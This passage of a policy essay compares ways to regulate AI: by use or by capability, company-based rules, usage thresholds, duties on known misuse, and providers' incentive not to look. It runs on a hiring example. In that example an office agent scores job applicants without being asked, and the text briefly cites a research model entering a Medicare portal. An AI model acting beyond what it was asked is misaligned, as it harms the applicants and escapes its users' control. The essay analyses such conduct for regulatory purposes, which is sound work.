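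The data needed depend on their purpose. Summaries may be enough for a rule based on how common a use is. A case against one employer needs the employer's own file on the vacancy, and asking for that file intrudes far less than reading everyone's chats.

A design like Anthropic's customer-held logs could in principle work for hiring too. The checks would run on the employer's own records and alert its compliance staff to any ranking of applicants, without sending the CVs to anyone. This would help an employer that wants to stop its recruiters from breaking the rules. But an employer that approved of the ranking could ignore the alert, unless the law required it to keep the alert for an inspector.

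## Can the tests be combined?

Several laws already combine tests. California's companion-chatbot law defines the chatbots it covers by capability, but some of its duties begin only when a particular event occurs in a conversation. The EU AI Act classifies models by capability and systems by stated purpose, but keeps the two classifications separate, so putting a stronger model behind an assistant doesn't make the assistant high-risk.

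Combining tests helps only if one makes up for a weakness in another. Possible designs can be compared on four points: whether a company can work out its duties before release, while it can still change the product; whether it can escape them by changing its wording; how soon the rule responds when customers find a new use; and how much of people's activity someone has to record and read. The AI Act's stated-purpose test lets companies work out their duties early and requires little monitoring, but it is easy to escape through wording and slow to respond to new uses. A test based purely on use is harder to escape by relabelling, but companies can't apply it in advance and someone has to monitor what people do.

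### Should the law regulate uses or models?

The best-known case for regulating uses comes from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes murder whatever the weapon and has no special regime for making hammers. Similarly, American law regulated browsers and websites but not their underlying technical protocols. Perault also argues that rules on building models burden start-ups most, because large companies can afford the lawyers. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot", an indirect way to prevent fraud when the state could prosecute fraudsters. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast episode from January 2026, adds that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and quick to go out of date.

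Perault mainly wants governments to enforce existing laws against harmful conduct, which differs from classifying systems by use, as New York City does. In the hiring case, the employer would not have to test the assistant or notify anyone before ranking the 200 applicants, but it would have to answer for the result under discrimination law. This approach requires almost no monitoring, but it leaves the rejected applicants to find evidence of discrimination.

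Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare reliance on older laws to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder. They want the US Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

The British Substack writer oliritchie answers the hammer analogy well in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The law regulates how people drive, but it also requires carmakers to fit seat belts. If a model has to resist attempts to get around its safeguards, a regulator can ask a few developers once or ask thousands of intermediaries who lack the expertise. This argument applies to part of the hiring problem. The assistant's provider could test once whether the same CV scores lower with an earlier date of birth, so that 5,000 employers don't each have to run the test. But only the employer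 knows what the job requires and who got it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) disputes the assumption that rules on use are less burdensome. The paper's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. A social network's algorithm affects who sees a job advert, so an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to post one there. Judges might have rejected that reading, but employers would have had to rely on them to do so. New York's narrower definition has the opposite problem, because employers can decide that it doesn't cover them.

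Surveillance is another concern. Mowshowitz, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, argues that rules on use end in "universal surveillance", whereas a developer can comply on its own with rules on the technology. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, called this a serious misunderstanding. New York's experience suggests that Mowshowitz was too pessimistic, since the city watched hardly anyone, but it also found hardly any violations.

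The two sides can overlap. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* notes that a fraud law looks like a rule on use, but if it makes developers liable for their customers' fraud, it forces them to change how they build models. Other work addresses both sides. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) considers regulating AI as a technology as well as in particular applications, and AI Now Institute's *Regulate AI Throughout the Entire Life Cycle of Development* asks US states to cover everything from data collection to deployment.

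### Capability duties for developers, use duties for deployers

The obvious compromise is to give developers duties based on what their models can do and deployers duties based on how they use those models. The EU already does this in part, although it still defines high-risk uses mostly by the provider's intention. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) criticized the EU debate for focusing on a type of model and neglecting how companies deploy high-risk ones.

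Recent American drafts focus on developers. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), a federal draft from June covers developers of frontier models and leaves out most deployers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. If the override reached laws like Colorado's, the employer in the hiring case could lose its duties just as the developer gained some. For the rules on developers, the Center for Data Innovation wants a federal body to write and update a definition of frontier models based on dangerous capabilities.

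Economic theory gives a reason for regulating both levels. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general technology and a specialist company that adapts it for one market. The two share the revenue, and each can pay to make the product safer. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what can go wrong. Every unit of safety earns the two companies $2 million, which they split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*² million dollars. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 units, because further safety would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product ends up with 1.0 units of safety, and each company earns $0.75 million.

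| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75m | $0.75m |
| 0.9 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.90m | $0.09m |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the final product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $0.84m | $0.84m |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 regardless of what the developer does, so it stops investing in safety. The product ends up less safe than it would be with no rule. In the third row, both companies have to contribute, and both end up better off because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split, but the mechanism is the same.

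Writing in Fast Company Middle East, the researchers define a "weak" rule as one that requires no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway, and stress that the model doesn't measure any existing law. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how safe a product is and punish every breach, which New York could not do. The result fits a recruitment app built on someone else's AI model better than it fits an employer with a chat window, since the employer doesn't share revenue with the provider. Still, it is a reason to worry about a law that puts all the duties for hiring on the recruitment app.

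Under this design, the employer that ranks the 200 applicants has duties regardless of the assistant's terms. The provider has duties only if its model is powerful enough, and those would concern weapons or hacking. The office agent is a harder case, because the employer's duties would depend on a step that the manager never asked for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation (2025)* favours looking at the whole chain of risk in a use case, not only the AI system. For a vacancy, that would include the mailbox the manager connected and what the recruiter did with the shortlist.

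### Regulating the largest developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They use the amount only as an illustration.

Their main reason is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Counting operations also requires debatable choices, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. Under a company-based rule, nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one,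 because the developer regularly reports any major new capabilities it has found.

US regulators oversee many banks as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. A developer could try to stay under the spending limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for common control, and with so few companies at the frontier, this would be easy to notice.

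Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a related design, in which a self-regulatory organisation's rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

These proposals would do little for the 180 rejected applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on severe risks at the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. If the assistant's provider spends $2 billion a year, the law covers it but may not address hiring. If the provider is a small firm, the law doesn't cover it. The employer has no duties in either case.

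For agents, one advantage of a company-based rule is that it doesn't depend on a product's stated purpose. The OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal was a research model, so a regulator had no such product to classify. A rule on how the company trains and contains its models could still have applied.

### Letting evidence of use correct the label

A stated purpose could also decide a system's class until evidence contradicts it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider's own marketing can count as such evidence, and the FDA also considers a product's design and customers. A law could let an authority present evidence of actual use, and the provider would then have to comply with the high-risk rules, block the use or show that the evidence is wrong.

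The provider could still classify its product before release, but that classification could change later. Any new classification would have to apply only from then on, and the provider would need time to comply. The burden of proof would also matter. Colorado's draft presumption puts it on the company, which has better access to the facts than an applicant does.

One employer using the assistant to rank applicants is weak evidence of what the provider sells, so it would not change the assistant's class, but thousands of employers doing the same might. An authority could test the agent without waiting to see how customers use it, by giving it a mailbox of 200 invented applications and the instruction "fill the vacancy". If the agent scores the applicants without being asked, a clause forbidding its use in hiring is weak evidence of what the product is for. This test is inexpensive and exposes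 nobody's data, but it can find only the uses that a tester thinks to try.

### Duties that begin at a level of use

Legislators could replace the argument about evidence with a numerical threshold, as the Digital Services Act does for total users. For example, a provider might take on duties once customers held 5,500 hiring conversations a month on its service.

The threshold should probably be a count, not a share. If a large provider has 5,000 hiring conversations out of 10 million and a small one has 500 out of 50,000, their shares are 0.05% and 1%. A threshold of 0.5% would catch only the small provider, although the large one hosts ten times as many hiring conversations.

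The rule also has to account for measurement error. In the earlier example, the provider could only narrow the number of real hiring conversations to between 4,000 and 6,000. If the duty began when the top of the range passed 5,500, this provider would be covered, but it could avoid the duty by measuring more carefully and narrowing the range to, for example, 4,600 to 5,400. A rule that used the bottom of the range would reward careless measurement, because a wider range would make the duty less likely to apply.

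The 200 applicants would be protected only if enough other employers had already used the assistant in the same way. Uses by agents would also be hard to count, because one vacancy might involve 200 separate tool calls.

### A duty to act on known misuse

The Council of the EU's 2022 text would have required a provider that learned of misuse to take proportionate measures against it. This duty would not have changed the product's class. If the provider found that the employer was ranking applicants, it could warn the employer, refuse such requests or close the account. These measures would probably not help the 180 people already rejected, but they might help later applicants. The provider of the office agent could also change it to ask the manager before scoring anyone.

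The AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents also depend on what a provider knows. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the limits of these rules could leave serious incidents unreported, and cites the Medicare breach as one example.

The designs have different strengths on the four questions:

| Design | Certainty before release | Resistance to relabelling | Speed with new uses | Cost of observation |
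|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability duties for developers, use duties for deployers | High for developers; deployers must plan their use | High for developers; deployers can misdescribe their process | Good if deployers are honest | Low for developers, high across many deployers |
| Company-based | Very high | High | Depends on what companies must report | Low, because there are few companies |
| Stated purpose that evidence can rebut | Moderate, because the class can change | High if authorities can get the evidence | Slow, except where a test finds the use | Moderate |
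| Duty from a level of use | Clear rule, uncertain date | High | Slow until the use is common | Moderate, from samples |
| Duty to act on known misuse | High | High | Fast once the provider notices | Low if nobody has to look |

### The incentive not to know

If a provider's duties begin only when it learns how its system is used, it has a reason not to find out. At the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for Clio, a provider could analyse 10 million conversations for about $4,900. Meeting the duties that follow from a discovery could cost far more, and a competitor that deletes its logs would avoid them.

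American internet law had this problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a defamatory publication on its system because it had no reason to know about it. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher, partly because it screened its message boards. The service that tried to remove harmful posts took on more liability than the one that didn't screen them. Congress reversed that result in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

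Capability thresholds can have the same effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers will avoid investigating or disclosing it, even though most of what the public knows about these risks comes from them. Developers may also prefer not to hear about risks from outsiders. oliritchie notes that a company could become liable for negligence if it fails to act on a new risk reported to it by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government.

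Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that detailed rules can't anticipate all the functions of a general model. Performance standards and liability are more flexible, but they only work if a regulator or court can detect bad results, which is hard when one product does so many things. Coglianese and Crum instead favour "management-based" regulation, which legally requires a company to identify its own risks, plan for them and keep monitoring, so that failing to look for risks is itself a breach. US meat processors already work this way, with their own hazard plans and records that inspectors check.

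The assistant's provider would have to list hiring as a likely use, which its own terms show it has considered, then sample conversations to see how often it happens and respond. The office agent's maker would have to study how the agent handles ordinary instructions such as "fill the vacancy". Unlike the AI Act's current monitoring rules, the duty has to apply whatever the product's class. The weakness is that a company can write an impressive plan but give its classifier a badly worded question. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators would need enough money and expert staff to detect this.

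Protecting companies that look for misuse would be a useful addition. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, an online service doesn't lose its exemption from liability merely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. An AI law could similarly waive penalties for the period before a provider found a misuse, if the provider reported it and acted within a fixed time. The time limit is important because US courts have read section 230 so broadly that it has protected services that knew about unlawful posts and left them up.

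Legislators can also treat a company as knowing what it should have found out. For civil penalties under US consumer product law, a company's knowledge includes what it would have learned by taking due care. A provider whose terms forbid using its system for hiring could hardly argue that it had never considered that use.

To address the problem of unwelcome test results, oliritchie would keep the testing institute separate from the regulator and limit what they can share. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. This works because pilots want to avoid penalties for mistakes the regulator may already know about. An AI provider would have less reason to report a misuse that nobody else can see, so it would probably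 need a duty to report as well as protection from penalties.

None of these remedies works for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor how people use them. If an employer uses an open-weight model to rank job applicants, the duty to disclose the ranking has to fall on the employer.
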